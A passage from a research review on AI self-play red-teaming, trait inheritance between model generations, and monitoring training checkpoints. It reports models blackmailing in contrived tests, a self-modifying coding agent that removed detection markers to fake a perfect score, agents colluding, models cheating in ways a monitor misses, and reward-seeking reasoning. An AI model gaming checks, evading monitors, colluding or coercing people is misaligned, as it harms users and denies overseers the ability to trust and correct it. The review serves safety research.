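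Harmless targets turned out to be necessary to keep false alarms rare. In the best version, they made up half of the training, and it compared with the larger Claude Opus 4.6 as follows:

| Measure | Trained Haiku 4.5 | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Audit quality | 72.7 | 68.0 |
| Realism | 14.0 | 13.1 |

The trained auditor scored 99.6 for avoiding false alarms. Its realism score rose from 4.6, even though the reward didn't target realism separately. It also did well on targets whose misbehavior came from training instead of instructions. Its strategy narrowed too, though toward a good method, as it increasingly ran controlled experiments in which it varied the situation and compared the target's responses. Auditors that trained on several families of target models used a wider range of strategies, much like Wallace and colleagues' attackers.

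The experiment shows that an auditor can learn to exploit its judge even when the targets stay the same. It doesn't show what would happen in coevolution, because the targets did not learn from the audits. A target that trained against the auditor might learn to behave well only in situations that resembled an audit.

### Which predictions hold

The evidence supports the predictions that attackers will repeat themselves and exploit a judge when they can. The predicted blanket refusal didn't occur in the self-play experiments that rewarded answers to harmless requests. In Tava's runs, for example, refusals rose by at most two in 56 harmless requests. A milder form of the prediction holds, since Self-RedTeam's models consistently refused somewhat more than models in which only the defender trained.

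Whether defenders forget is largely untested. Wallace and colleagues came closest to testing it, by matching saved attackers with both earlier and later defenders. The early attackers did poorly, but they may have been too weak to reveal any forgetting. Self-RedTeam keeps plain harmful requests in training whatever its attacker does. On one benchmark, the four models that started with safety training ended up answering at most 0.5% of such requests. That is encouraging, but the runs lasted only 200 steps, which may be too few for slow forgetting to appear. Nobody has yet removed the plain requests to see whether the models would then forget how to refuse them. *Be Your Own Red Teamer* retrains the model on stored experience, so another test would be to compare runs with and without that storage.

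These experiments don't show goal drift either. A defender that refuses a harmless request may have failed to recognize it as harmless, or it may have learned to prefer refusing. The improvement with hidden reasoning suggests that recognition was at least part of the problem in the Llama models. Researchers could distinguish the two explanations by asking the model, in a separate conversation, whether the request is harmful. If it answers no but still refuses the request, better recognition won't fix the problem.

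Nobody has tested whether training a model to play the attacker changes its behavior on other tasks. Self-RedTeam trains the same weights to attack and defend, so a model released as an assistant would also have been rewarded for disguising harmful requests. A habit of misleading others could carry over to users, and tests of refusal and compliance wouldn't detect it. This may be the best argument for giving the attacker and defender separate adapters, even if that doesn't make the defender more robust, because developers can delete the attacker's adapter before release.

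## AI systems that help to build their successors

Developers also use AI to build new AI, usually without making systems compete. In November 2026, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in the rapid Gemini 4 releases, but stressed that people would continue to oversee the process. According to Faisal (2026), in *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself*, this help includes designing architectures, tuning settings, generating training data and debugging. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says the company also delegates a growing share of development to AI, but that no system yet designs its successor by itself. Even when people direct this work, a model can pass its traits on to the next one.

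### What remains of coevolution without an opponent

Cycling and disengagement depend on opponents that adapt, so there is little reason to expect them when a model writes code or training data for its successor. Three other features of coevolution remain: each model inherits something from earlier ones, developers use tests to help decide which versions to keep, and the judges in those tests often come from the same line of models as the candidates.

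A second judge is less useful if it learned from the first and has the same blind spots. Suppose each judge misses 10% of faults. If their mistakes are independent, both will miss only 1% of faults, but if their blind spots are the same, both will miss the same 10%.

A trait can pass from an earlier model to a later one by several routes:

| What the earlier model supplies | How a trait could pass on | What changes |
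|---|---|---|
| Training data | The successor imitates its answers | Weights |
| Tasks | The successor practices some skills and neglects others | Weights |
| Grades | Training favors whatever the earlier model prefers | Weights |
| Code and tools | The successor works with software that the earlier model altered | Software, and weights if the code is for training |
| Memories and transcripts | The successor reads what the earlier model did | Context only |

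Only a change in weights can be goal drift as defined here. A bad memory or tool can do just as much harm while it is in use, but developers can delete it and get the old behavior back.

### Traits that survive filtering

Deleting an older model's answers that show an unwanted trait does surprisingly little to keep that trait out of a new model trained on the rest. This matters for Google because Google DeepMind's *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties* traces most of Gemini's safety-related traits to pretraining and supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from example answers. The researchers don't claim that this holds for other model families.

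Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail*, an informal research update from June 2026, examines three "hereditary" traits of Gemini models. The models express negative emotion when a user keeps telling them they are wrong, doubt that the year is 2026, and resort to blackmail in a highly contrived test scenario. The researchers took 10,000 prompts from the training data of Olmo 3, an open model without these traits, and had several teacher models answer them. They then trained the pretrained version of Gemini 3 Flash on each set of answers.

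The student doubted the date and blackmailed after learning from Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers, but not after learning from the answers in Olmo's own data, which two unrelated models had written. The prompts and the student were the same, so the teacher's answers must have made the difference. Negative emotion, however, fell with the new prompts, whichever teacher had answered them.

To study blackmail, the researchers then chose 540 prompts where an answer involved role-play, and to study date confusion, 734 where an answer mentioned a date. Replacing Gemini's answers to these prompts with Olmo's removed the trait, but deleting the prompts had almost no effect. Blackmail was especially easy to pass on. It increased even when Gemini's answers to just 89 prompts from a safety dataset were added and all the other answers came from Olmo's data.

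Replacing an answer gives the student a different example to follow, whereas deleting it leaves the student to learn how to respond only from the same teacher's remaining answers. The researchers aren't sure how those answers carry the trait. Some may contain versions of it too mild for a filter to catch, or the student may infer what kind of assistant would write such answers and take on the rest of that character.

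*Open distillation of hereditary traits* (Conmy, 2026) found the same difference between deleting and replacing training examples in open models from different companies. The teacher, Gemma 4 31B, blackmailed in nearly every test. Training on its answers raised the blackmail rate of a large Nvidia model from 4.7% to 25.8%. Deleting 844 role-play prompts out of 20,000 left the rate at 26.2%, while replacing the answers to those prompts with answers from a model that rarely blackmailed cut it to 8.7%. A smaller student, Qwen3.5-9B, didn't pick up blackmail at all.

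Conmy also studied political censorship. In a test on subjects that the Chinese government censors, the teacher denied about 44% of the documented facts and the untrained student denied about 1%. A filter found only four China-related items among the 20,000 training examples. The student trained on the rest still denied about 35% of the facts. Adding 660 questions about China, with honest answers from another model, reduced this to about 5%.

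These changes are in the weights, so they last. Blackmail is the trait that looks most like goal drift, but researchers at Google DeepMind think Gemini blackmails because it tends to role-play. A student model that inherits this tendency may be acting out the test's story without pursuing a goal of its own.

### Traits that pass through lists of numbers

A model can even pass a trait to another model through data unrelated to that trait. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues gave a model a preference for owls, had it write sequences of numbers, and trained another copy of the original model on them. The copy came to prefer owls too, an effect they called subliminal learning. Anthropic's post about the work reports that models also became misaligned after training on a misaligned model's written reasoning, although the researchers had kept only examples that were correct and looked aligned. Neither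 language models nor the researchers could reliably spot the traits in the data.

A short calculation makes this less mysterious. Suppose the teacher's weights differ from the original model's by a small amount δ, and the matrix J describes how the output for some prompt changes with the weights. The teacher's output then differs from the original's by about Jδ. If a student with the original weights takes one small step toward imitating that output, measured by squared error, its weights move by

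Δθ = η JᵀJδ,

where η is the step size. The overlap between this move and the teacher's own change is

δ · Δθ = η |Jδ|²,

which can't be negative. So whatever the prompt is about, imitation tends to move the student in the teacher's direction and never directly away from it. This depends on a shared starting point. In a model with different weights, producing the same numbers may require an unrelated change. Google DeepMind's teacher and student had different starting points, so subliminal learning probably doesn't explain the hereditary traits.

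In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tracked a preference for owls through ten generations of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. Each generation was a fresh copy of the original model, trained on number sequences from the generation before. The first teachers mentioned owls in every answer to questions about choosing an animal, their students in 55.6% of answers, and the tenth generation in 21.1%. The original model mentioned owls in none of its 300 answers.

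When the researchers removed the standing instructions used in training, the tenth generation stopped mentioning owls. But its internal activity still differed from the original model's in much the same direction as the teachers' did. When the researchers added the average difference between a tenth-generation model and the original to the original's activity, the original mentioned owls in 18.9% of answers, again without the instructions. The tenth generation therefore still had the preference, though its behavior in this setting didn't show it.

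The researchers chose two of their three lineages because the teachers produced plenty of usable number sequences, so a typical lineage might lose the trait sooner. They also trained only a small set of added weights, and Nief and colleagues found that the effect disappeared when training updated all of a model's weights.

*Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026) tests a more worrying trait, a preference for destructive actions such as deleting records. After an extra filter removed only one of 1,200 training examples, transfer averaged 41.8% over three runs, compared with 35.5% before. In one run, removing that example raised transfer from 8.8% to 27.8%, so results from a single student are weak evidence of how well a filter works. Blocking the main route of transfer can also push students away from the teacher's preference. In *The Balloon Effect* (2026),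 researchers held constant the values that carried a teacher's preference for ravens over snails, and the students shifted toward snails in all five tests. Another pair of animals showed little or no effect.

### Whether inherited traits grow

A weak trait is a bigger concern if it gets stronger with each generation. In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) gave models one of seven traits, such as sycophancy, misalignment or superstitious optimism, and trained each generation on its predecessor's outputs. When every generation started from the original model and imitated its predecessor, the traits mostly held steady or faded.

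Amplification, defined as a rise in a trait of at least 15 points out of 100 in the fourth cycle or later, occurred in only 12 of 270 runs that used documents as training data. In runs that used chat answers, small changes could prevent it. In one setting, optimism grew when the first model learned from 24 examples but faded when it learned from 26. Models whose traits grew usually became less coherent, and one eventually answered mostly in lucky emojis.

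Traits grew much more reliably under continual preference training. Each cycle trained the model to favor its latest outputs over the original model's, and the next cycle continued from the updated weights. The models stayed fairly coherent, though their sentences became shorter. When every cycle restarted from the original model, the growth almost always disappeared.

Suppose one cycle of preference training raises a trait by 10 points. Five cycles that each start from the previous cycle's model would raise it from 20 to 70, but five that each start from the original model would all end at 30. Imitation also loses some of the trait with each copy, and the Price equation would count that loss as transmission.

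Real development mixes fresh starts with continual training. A newly pretrained model is a fresh start, even if its data include older models' writing, while repeated updates to a released model are closer to continual training. Roe and colleagues' results suggest that developers should worry more about the updates. But they assumed that users always prefer the newest outputs, and real users might turn against a trait once it became extreme.

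### Tasks and grades from an earlier model

A model that sets tasks influences what its successor practices. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested models that had trained on coding tasks they set themselves, using the Absolute Zero method. All of them became less safe, although the tasks contained nothing openly harmful. When the researchers trained two 7-billion-parameter models this way and tested them every 10 steps for 200 steps, safety declined gradually. Safety training afterward raised one model's share of safe answers from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its starting level.

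Focusing would predict this result, since the coding reward didn't depend on whether the models refused harmful requests. However, several of the models started as base models, which hadn't yet been trained to refuse such requests, so they had less safe behavior to lose. Qi and colleagues also found that ordinary training on harmless data can weaken refusals, so the models' safety might have declined just as much if people had written the tasks.

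Shao and colleagues also tested an agent that operates a computer and chooses what to practice based on its failures. At first it refused harmful instructions and avoided phishing websites. After training, it followed the instructions and clicked on the sites.

There is less evidence about the effects of grades. A solver that grades its own answers can learn to agree with itself instead of being right, but this doesn't show what happens when an older model grades a newer one. Panickssery and colleagues found in 2024 that language models may recognize and favor their own outputs. A grader with this bias could favor successors that resemble it, including those that share its faults. Researchers could test this by training two copies of the same model, each with a grader that has a different known bias, and checking whether each copy picks up its grader's bias.

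### Changes to code, tools and memory

A system can also change a lot while its language model's weights stay the same. The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Jenny Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2025, is a coding agent that rewrites its own program. It keeps an archive of versions, any of which can produce new ones, and scores each new version on programming tasks. Its success rate on one benchmark rose from 20% to 50%.

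In a separate experiment, the researchers had the system try to stop its agents from falsely claiming to have used a tool. One version got a perfect score by removing the markers that the test used to detect false claims, so its score no longer measured the task. Any descendants of that version could have inherited the trick. The researchers found it because they had a record of each version's code changes.

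Selection can also make a system less safe without any cheating. Shao and colleagues used an automatic method to improve the procedure that a coding agent followed. The new procedure generated three solutions and combined or chose among them. The agent's refusal rate on harmful requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6%. If the three attempts are independent and the procedure refuses only when all of them do, we would expect a rate of

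0.363³ = 0.048, or 4.8%.

This is close to the measured 5.6%, so the procedure may have just given the model three chances to comply, without changing how likely it was to refuse on each attempt.

Agents also wrote tools with security flaws, or used safe tools carelessly, in 65.5% of test cases on average. When given public software with hidden malicious code, even the most cautious model refused to turn it into a tool only 7.3% of the time. Asking the model to check for safety first raised the refusal rate to 69%, so much of the problem was that it did not check unless asked.

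Memory had a similar effect on a 480-billion-parameter coding model. After it stored lessons from three rounds of ordinary software work, its refusal rate on harmful requests fell from 99.4% to 54.4%. Telling it to treat the memories only as references raised the rate to 66.9%. A simulated customer-service agent changed more suddenly. It behaved safely for more than 50 rounds, then granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and started giving refunds too freely.

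*Alignment Tipping Process* (Han, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) trained a small model to use a coding tool on mathematics problems, then gave it a history of easy problems that didn't require the tool. Over five rounds, its tool use on hard problems fell from 57.3% to 17.2%, and its accuracy fell from 59.2% to 45.2%. Using the tool reduced the score by 0.5 points compared with answering directly, and a right answer to a hard problem earned 5 points, so the tool was worth using if it raised the chance of a right answer by more than 10 percentage points. The model seems to have carried over a habit that suited easy problems, which is more a mistake in judgment than a change of aim.

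Han and colleagues also had eight agents decide whether to collude. If enough of them did, each colluder's capital grew by 20%, and otherwise it shrank by 20%. Agents that stayed out kept what they had. If p is the chance that collusion succeeds, a colluder's capital is multiplied on average by

1.2p + 0.8(1 − p),

which is above 1 when p is above one half. When only two or four colluders were needed, the agents saw collusion succeed and did it more often, even after training against it. When six or eight were needed, early failures put them off. In both cases, they were responding to evidence about what would pay, and the training against collusion was too weak to outweigh it.

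Menon and colleagues tested whether stronger models would continue a weaker one's mistakes. The agents ran a simulated portfolio with instructions to maximize profit, while messages urged them to reduce emissions instead. All the models except GPT-4o-mini, the oldest, kept to the goal for 30 steps with only minor lapses. But when the other models took over after GPT-4o-mini had drifted from the goal, several continued its drift. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the goal.

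In a version where the goal changed partway through, most models recognized the new goal after taking over. They put new money into the right stocks but failed to sell the wrong ones that GPT-4o-mini had bought. A model that takes over an earlier model's code could similarly have the right aims and still leave harmful parts of the code running.

### Behavior that spreads between agents

Behavior can also spread among agents that work at the same time. In Han and colleagues' collusion game, every agent could see the others' actions and outcomes. When success required four colluders, training against collusion cut the collusion rate from 76.8% to as low as 35.7%, but the rate rose again over the following rounds. Each agent also saw its own results, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of imitation from that of direct experience.

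This is contagion within a group, which differs from descent. An agent picks up the habit from what it sees, so a fresh copy of the same model starts without it. In descent, training puts the trait into the new model's weights, so every copy has it from the start. Contagion can spread within a single job, but developers can stop it by restarting the agents with an empty history.

A cheat that spreads among agents can pass to the next model if developers train that model on the group's transcripts. If the cheat has spread to 40% of the agents, for example, the successor would learn from data in which cheating is common, even if the model that produced the data rarely cheats when working alone. Deleting the obvious cases might not help much, as with blackmail. Replacing them with honest attempts at the same tasks would probably work better.

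### Faults that correction leaves in place

*Will AI systems drift into misalignment?* (Clymer, Westover and Khandelwal) considers how a line of models might go wrong even though developers keep correcting it. Every change to a model could introduce misalignment. Developers fix only the faults their tests reveal, so hidden faults become more common over time.

For example, suppose each new version has a 10% chance of acquiring a serious fault and the tests miss one fault in ten. The chance of a new hidden fault is then 1% per version. If hidden faults never go away, the chance that the line has at least one after 50 versions is

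1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 40%.

But the experiments on lineages suggest that traits often fade when each generation starts from a fresh model. If a hidden fault has a 20% chance of disappearing with each new version, the chance that the current version has one levels off at

0.01 / (0.01 + 0.20) ≈ 5%.

The argument depends heavily on how long faults last, which seems to depend on how developers train their models. It is more persuasive when developers keep updating one model than when they train each new model from scratch.

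Good evidence supports the premise that tests miss some faults. Conmy's filter removed almost nothing from a dataset, yet a model trained on that data still learned to deny facts. In Vo and colleagues' models, a preference for owls did not show when the instructions changed.

It is less clear why changes should tend toward hidden misalignment. Clymer and colleagues compare an aligned model to a warm pot in a cold room, a special state that random motion tends to destroy. But they point out that a misaligned model that passes every test is in a special state too. The argument therefore holds only if there are far more ways to be secretly misaligned than to be aligned, and if a model can move from alignment to secret misalignment without its performance ever dropping, since training would otherwise push it back. As far as they know, nobody has tested these claims.

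In a simulated population of 10,000 agents, each with its own chance of becoming misaligned, drift was surprisingly slow because agents that drifted quickly tended to get caught and be replaced by stable ones. Alignment fell with the logarithm of time, so the population lost about as much between steps 100 and 1,000 as between steps 10 and 100. Alignment fell faster when few of the original agents were stable.

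A small experiment with real models was inconclusive. Training on ordinary instructions barely affected a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, while GPT-4o-mini became more misaligned and then less so. Clymer and colleagues think their hypothesis is probably either wrong or harmless in practice, but they expect hidden faults to become harder to detect as models improve.

### What designers can choose to keep

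Developers don't have to accept everything a model inherits. They can return to an earlier checkpoint, take training answers from another company's model, or use an unrelated judge. AI can also help them correct faults.

In August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, reported on agents that tackled ten known problems, including deception, sycophancy and reward hacking. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8. For each problem, five of them spent up to 48 hours proposing training methods, trying them on a model of about 2 to 7 billion parameters, and building on one another's results. The score on each benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

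(new score − old score) / (1 − old score).

Raising a score from 0.6 to 0.8 counted as one half. The agents tried to increase the geometric mean of these values over three to five benchmarks, so a method had to improve every benchmark to score above zero. Methods that significantly damaged general skills didn't count.

For all ten problems, the top method also improved the model's results on a benchmark that the agents had never seen. The methods selected for further testing still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. When the agents worked on only one benchmark, the improvement didn't generalize, much as players in a contest improve only where their opponents test them.

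The researchers also collected 30 ideas from 28 people with experience in AI safety, covering seven of the problems. The best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven. This comparison favors the agents because only the agents could revise their methods, and because their winning methods were the best of roughly 150 attempts.

The experiment changed the models' weights, and it is good evidence that AI can help correct faults that people already know how to measure. It is much weaker evidence about the hidden faults that Clymer and colleagues discuss, because the agents need a benchmark to work toward.

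The rules of the experiment also banned training data from the agents themselves or from any larger model, which closed one route of inheritance. But the agents wrote the training code, and the monitor that approved it also ran on Claude Opus 4.8, so a flaw in the code could still have reached the trained models if the agents and the monitor had the same blind spot. Having another company's model review the code would be an easy way to look for such flaws.

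## What monitoring can detect

Developers can correct a failure only if some measurement reveals it. The oldest measurements, from the 1990s, track skill by replaying contests between saved players. Developers can fairly easily tell whether the score still measures the task when they have an outside check. Changes in traits and aims are the hardest to detect because they may be rare or appear only in situations that nobody tests.

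### Replaying contests between saved players

Cliff and Miller tested current players against their opponents' ancestors and showed the results in a grid called a CIAO plot, for "current individual versus ancestral opponent". After a run, side A's best player from each generation plays side B's best player from the same generation and from every earlier one. Each cell shows one result, shaded by how clearly A's player won. A master tournament, which Nolfi and Floreano used for their robots, adds opponents from later generations.

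The table gives invented results for three runs with four saved players on each side. Each number is the percentage of games that A's player wins, counting a tie as half a win.

| Run | Player | Against B1 | Against B2 | Against B3 | Against B4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady progress | A1 | 50 | 35 | 20 | 5 |
| | A2 | 65 | 50 | 35 | 20 |
| | A3 | 80 | 65 | 50 | 35 |
| | A4 | 95 | 80 | 65 | 50 |
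| Cycling | A1 | 50 | 0 | 100 | 50 |
| | A2 | 100 | 50 | 0 | 100 |
| | A3 | 0 | 100 | 50 | 0 |
| | A4 | 50 | 0 | 100 | 50 |
| Disengagement | A1 | 50 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| | A2 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| | A3 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| | A4 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

In the cycling run, both sides throw rock, then paper, then scissors, then rock again, so each new player beats the other side's previous one. In the disengagement run, the players are strings of 100 bits, and the string with more ones wins. Side A's players have 60, 90, 80 and 75 ones, and side B's have 60, 58, 54 and 50.

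If each player meets only the opponent with its own number during training, the training score stays at 50% in both the steady-progress run and the cycling run. The CIAO plot distinguishes the two runs by also showing each player's results against earlier opponents, in the cells to the left. In the steady-progress run, A4 wins 95% of its games against B1, and its win rate falls evenly as the opponents get more recent. In the cycling run, A4 ties with B1, loses to B2 and beats B3.

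In the disengagement run, both A and B get worse, but A's CIAO plot makes A look very successful. The master tournament shows B's decline in the cells on the right, which the CIAO plot leaves out: A1 beats B2, B3 and B4, although it only tied with B1. The tournament doesn't show that A has also got worse since A2, because even a weakened A beats every B. Detecting A's decline takes a test that doesn't depend on B, such as counting the ones.

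The cells on the right also form B's CIAO plot, since a game between A1 and B4 tests B4 against one of its opponent's ancestors. When a single model plays a symmetric game against itself, the two halves of the grid contain the same games, so developers need to play only one half.

### What a tartan pattern means

*Unpicking Tartan CIAO Plots* (Cartlidge and Bullock, 2004) examines 22 published plots. Eight showed progress, four showed none, and ten had an irregular "tartan" pattern of lines and rectangles. None had the regular diagonal bands that Cliff and Miller had predicted for cycling. Some researchers, including Nolfi and Floreano, had nevertheless treated tartan as evidence of cycling.

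Cartlidge and Bullock investigated what the pattern means by evolving two populations of rock-paper-scissors players for 256 generations, in three versions of the experiment. In the first, each player consisted of three numbers, its probabilities of throwing rock, paper and scissors, so most mutations changed its behavior only a little. The populations completed a cycle about every 40 generations, and the plot had clear diagonal bands after software blurred it and traced the edges.

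In the second version, a player was a small program that chose each throw according to the opponent's earlier ones. Mutations often had either no effect on a player's behavior or changed it completely. The populations still cycled, but irregularly, and the plot was tartan. The third version used the same programs but let them reproduce at random, regardless of their scores. The populations drifted without cycling, and the plot was tartan again.

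Tartan patterns seem to appear whenever players stay the same for a while and then change abruptly, whether or not selection causes the change. Cartlidge and Bullock could tell the two cases apart only by recording what the players did. In the second version, whenever B's best player took up rock, A's best player followed with paper, although A's also took up paper twice when B's had not just taken up rock. Under random reproduction, one side's throw didn't help predict the other's. Cartlidge and Bullock show one representative run of each version and didn't measure how different the two tartan plots were, so a more careful statistical test might separate them.

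Developers of language models could keep a similar record of tactics. In a cycle, attackers would, for example, stop using fictional framings after the defender learned to resist them, then return to them after the defender forgot. If tactics come and go regardless of what the defender does, chance is a better explanation.

### The cost of a tournament

With 100 checkpoints a side, a master tournament has 100 × 100 = 10,000 pairings, or 100,000 games at 10 games per pairing. The solver in Pu and colleagues' experiments wrote 128 answers per training step, or about 90,000 in a run of 700 steps. If a game takes one answer from each side, a full tournament would need about as many solver answers as the whole training run. That could be a large expense for a small project, though a minor one for a company training a frontier model.

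Ten games also give only a rough result for any one pairing. If the true win rate is 50%, the standard error is

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 10) = 0.16,

or 16 percentage points. A player's average over all 100 opponents is much more reliable, since it comes from 1,000 games and has a standard error of about 1.6 points. Developers should therefore look for patterns across many cells and replay any single surprising result.

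Saving fewer checkpoints quickly reduces the number of games needed, and ten per side would need only 1,000. But evenly spaced checkpoints can hide a cycle. If Cartlidge and Bullock had saved players only every 40 generations in their first version, each save would have fallen at about the same point in the cycle, and they would have seen little change. Irregular intervals make this less likely.

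### Opponents from other runs

Every opponent in a master tournament comes from the same run, so checking for global progress requires a cross-test against opponents from independent runs. *Global progress in competitive co-evolution* cross-tested the best predator and the best prey from the last 40 generations of each run. Two of the Generalist algorithm's predators scored at least 0.5 against 29 of the 30 prey from the other three algorithms.

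To use a cross-test as a monitor, developers could train a panel of opponents separately, keep it fixed, and never train the model against it. Testing 100 checkpoints against 20 opponents, with 10 games per pairing, would take 20,000 games. For a red-teaming defender, the panel could be attackers from other runs. A solver could answer questions from another run's proposer, if someone had checked the answers. Randomly generated opponents would take less compute to produce, but a good player soon beats nearly all of them, and the games then no longer measure anything.

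Independent runs can still share a weakness, as the Go programs that lost to ring attacks did. A panel of ordinary Go programs would probably have missed it.

### Comparing the score with the task

A model can stay skilled at a task for a while after its score has stopped measuring that task, so developers should check the score separately. They can calculate Pu and colleagues' gap between reward and accuracy at any checkpoint by grading the same answers twice, once with the players' own rule and once with an outside check.

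Developers should probably grade both a fixed set of questions and a fresh sample of current training questions at each checkpoint. The fixed set makes checkpoints comparable, but the score may first go wrong on the questions the players are writing now. When Pu and colleagues let invalid questions into training, the gap on the training questions widened well before accuracy on new questions collapsed. They suspect that replaying older questions delayed the collapse, but they don't have a full explanation.

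People have to grade the answers when no program can check them. At five minutes an answer, grading 500 answers takes about 42 hours per checkpoint. Grading a sample of 100 takes about eight hours and gives an accuracy estimate with a standard error of at most 5 percentage points. That is precise enough to detect a large gap, but not the start of a small one.

Developers also need to look at narrow tests separately, because an average can hide a collapse. Suppose a model takes ten tests. It falls from 70% to zero on one of them and gains 8 points on each of the other nine. Its average then changes by

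(9 × 8 − 70) / 10 = +0.2 points.

Monitoring many tests increases the risk of false alarms. If a developer checks 20 independent tests at the usual 5% significance level, the chance that at least one raises an alarm when nothing has changed is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. A standard correction divides the 5% by the number of comparisons. The robot study therefore used 1.67%, a third of 5%. The stricter threshold makes real changes harder to detect, so developers need larger samples or should repeat any test that raises an alarm.

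### How many answers it takes to see a trait change

To measure a trait, developers can give every checkpoint the same prompts and standing instructions and have the same judge score the answers. All three have to stay fixed, because a stricter judge could make an unchanged model look worse, and different instructions could hide a trait, as they hid the preference for owls in Vo and colleagues' tenth generation.

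Rare traits need large samples. To tell a rate p₁ from a rate p₂, the number of answers needed from each checkpoint is about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)².

The 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% significance level, and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real, which statisticians call 80% power. For rates of 1% and 2%, this gives

7.84 × (0.0099 + 0.0196) / 0.0001 ≈ 2,300.

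Detecting a doubling in how often a trait appears takes more answers when the trait is rarer. A rise from 10% to 20% would take about 200 answers per checkpoint, a rise from 1% to 2% about 2,300, and a rise from 0.1% to 0.2% about 23,500. Measuring one trait at 100 checkpoints with 2,300 answers each would take 230,000 answers, more than twice the number of games in the full tournament.

The formula assumes that the answers are independent. Suppose a developer collects 2,300 answers by asking each of 50 questions 46 times. If two answers to the same question have a correlation of 0.1, the sample is worth only

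2,300 / (1 + 45 × 0.1) ≈ 420

independent answers. Asking more questions a few times each is much better.

Comparing each checkpoint only with the one before can also miss slow drift. If a trait rises steadily from 1% to 2% over 100 checkpoints, each step adds only about 0.01 percentage points, far too little to detect. A developer would have a much better chance of seeing it by comparing the first checkpoint with the last or fitting a trend to all of them. (A trend line would miss a trait that rose and fell again, so the developer should look at the individual points too.)

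All of this requires knowing which trait to count, whereas blind comparison can reveal changes nobody expected. A reviewer sees answers from two checkpoints to the same prompt, in random order and without knowing which is later, and describes how they differ. If reviewers often mention something unexpected, such as more flattery, a new group of reviewers can compare new pairs for that trait only. If flattery has not changed, they should pick the later checkpoint as more flattering half the time. Detecting a shift from 50% to 55% takes about 780 pairs at the same power and significance level.

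### Following a trait through a single update

A developer can detect smaller changes with fewer answers by using the selection term, which Soubki and colleagues used to account for changes in sycophancy. The developer samples answers from the earlier checkpoint, scores each for the trait, and calculates how likely each answer is under both checkpoints. If the natural logarithm of an answer's probability rises from −50.0 to −49.7, the answer has become e^0.3 ≈ 1.35 times as likely. The covariance between these probability ratios and the trait scores estimates how much the trait has changed.

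In the earlier example, flattering answers rose from 20% to 28%. Comparing 500 answers from each checkpoint would estimate this rise of 8 percentage points with a standard error of 2.7 points. The selection term, estimated from just the 500 answers from the earlier checkpoint, would have a standard error of about 0.5 points. The selection term compares the checkpoints on the same answers, so much of the sampling noise cancels out. In practice the advantage would be smaller, because the ratios also vary for reasons unrelated to flattery.

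This method is less reliable for long answers because small changes in token probability compound. If every token in a 1,000-token answer becomes 0.1% more likely, the answer becomes 2.7 times as likely. If every token becomes 1% more likely, the answer becomes about 21,000 times as likely, and a few such answers will dominate the estimate. The method therefore works best on neighboring checkpoints. The probability ratios should average 1, so an average far from 1 is a sign that the estimate is unreliable.

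The selection term also misses any behavior absent from the earlier checkpoint's sample, since every trait score is then zero. This is a serious gap for behaviors like sabotage, where the first appearance matters most. For traits measured inside the network, Soubki and colleagues suggest rechecking the scoring method at different checkpoints, because the network may come to represent the same trait differently.

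A change in a trait doesn't show what the model is aiming at. The most direct test so far is Højmark and colleagues' method of giving two copies of a model opposite beliefs about their grader. It requires training two copies of each checkpoint, so developers would probably use it only on a few checkpoints where measurements that need less compute had already found a change.

### When the monitor becomes an opponent

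If training rewards a model for getting past a monitor, the monitor becomes another opponent, and the model is in the same position as the Go adversary that trained against frozen copies of KataGo. Suppose honest work on a task earns 1 half the time and 0 otherwise, while cheating always earns 1. A developer adds a monitor that detects one form of cheating and subtracts 1 for it. That form now earns 0, less than the 0.5 that honest work earns on average, but any form of cheating the monitor misses still earns 1.

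Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) produced this effect with a deliberately limited monitor in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*. When they penalized the cheating the monitor detected, an 8-billion-parameter model stopped cheating that way but cheated in another way in about a quarter of its attempts. The monitor raised no alarms, so a developer relying on it would have concluded that the cheating had stopped.

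GRAFT doesn't use the monitor's output in the reward. Cheating therefore earns the same reward whether or not the monitor catches it, so training doesn't favor evasion. The researchers freeze the original model and add two sets of new weights. Answers that the monitor flags change only one set, while other answers change both. After training, the researchers delete the set that learned from the flagged answers.

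After the deletion, the model hardly cheated, even in ways the monitor couldn't detect. A version that ignored the monitor but deleted the same weights still cheated in about 22% of its attempts, so the deletion alone doesn't explain the improvement. Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) caution in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* that they tested only small models and simple monitors.

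None of these experiments had players that changed as they competed, and such competition might add a difficulty. Opponents would mostly train against the complete model, including the weights that developers later delete, so the released version could have weaknesses that no opponent had learned to exploit.

Keeping a monitor out of the reward doesn't entirely prevent selection for models that evade it, because developers also use monitors to decide which models to keep. Suppose 20 training runs produce 15 models that cheat openly, two that cheat in ways the monitor misses, and three that are honest. If the developer discards every model that the monitor flags, hidden cheaters rise from 10% of the models to 40% of those that remain, even though no model has learned to evade the monitor. A second monitor that misses different kinds of cheating would help reveal the problem, if developers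 consult it only rarely and never use it to choose between runs.

### Reasoning that is harder to read

Developers also read the reasoning that models write before answering, which can give unusually direct evidence of the models' aims. OpenAI reports that training checkpoints of several frontier models reason explicitly about what the grader will reward, without special prompting. Counting such passages at each checkpoint would be an easy way to look for reward-seeking, as long as the reasoning stays readable.

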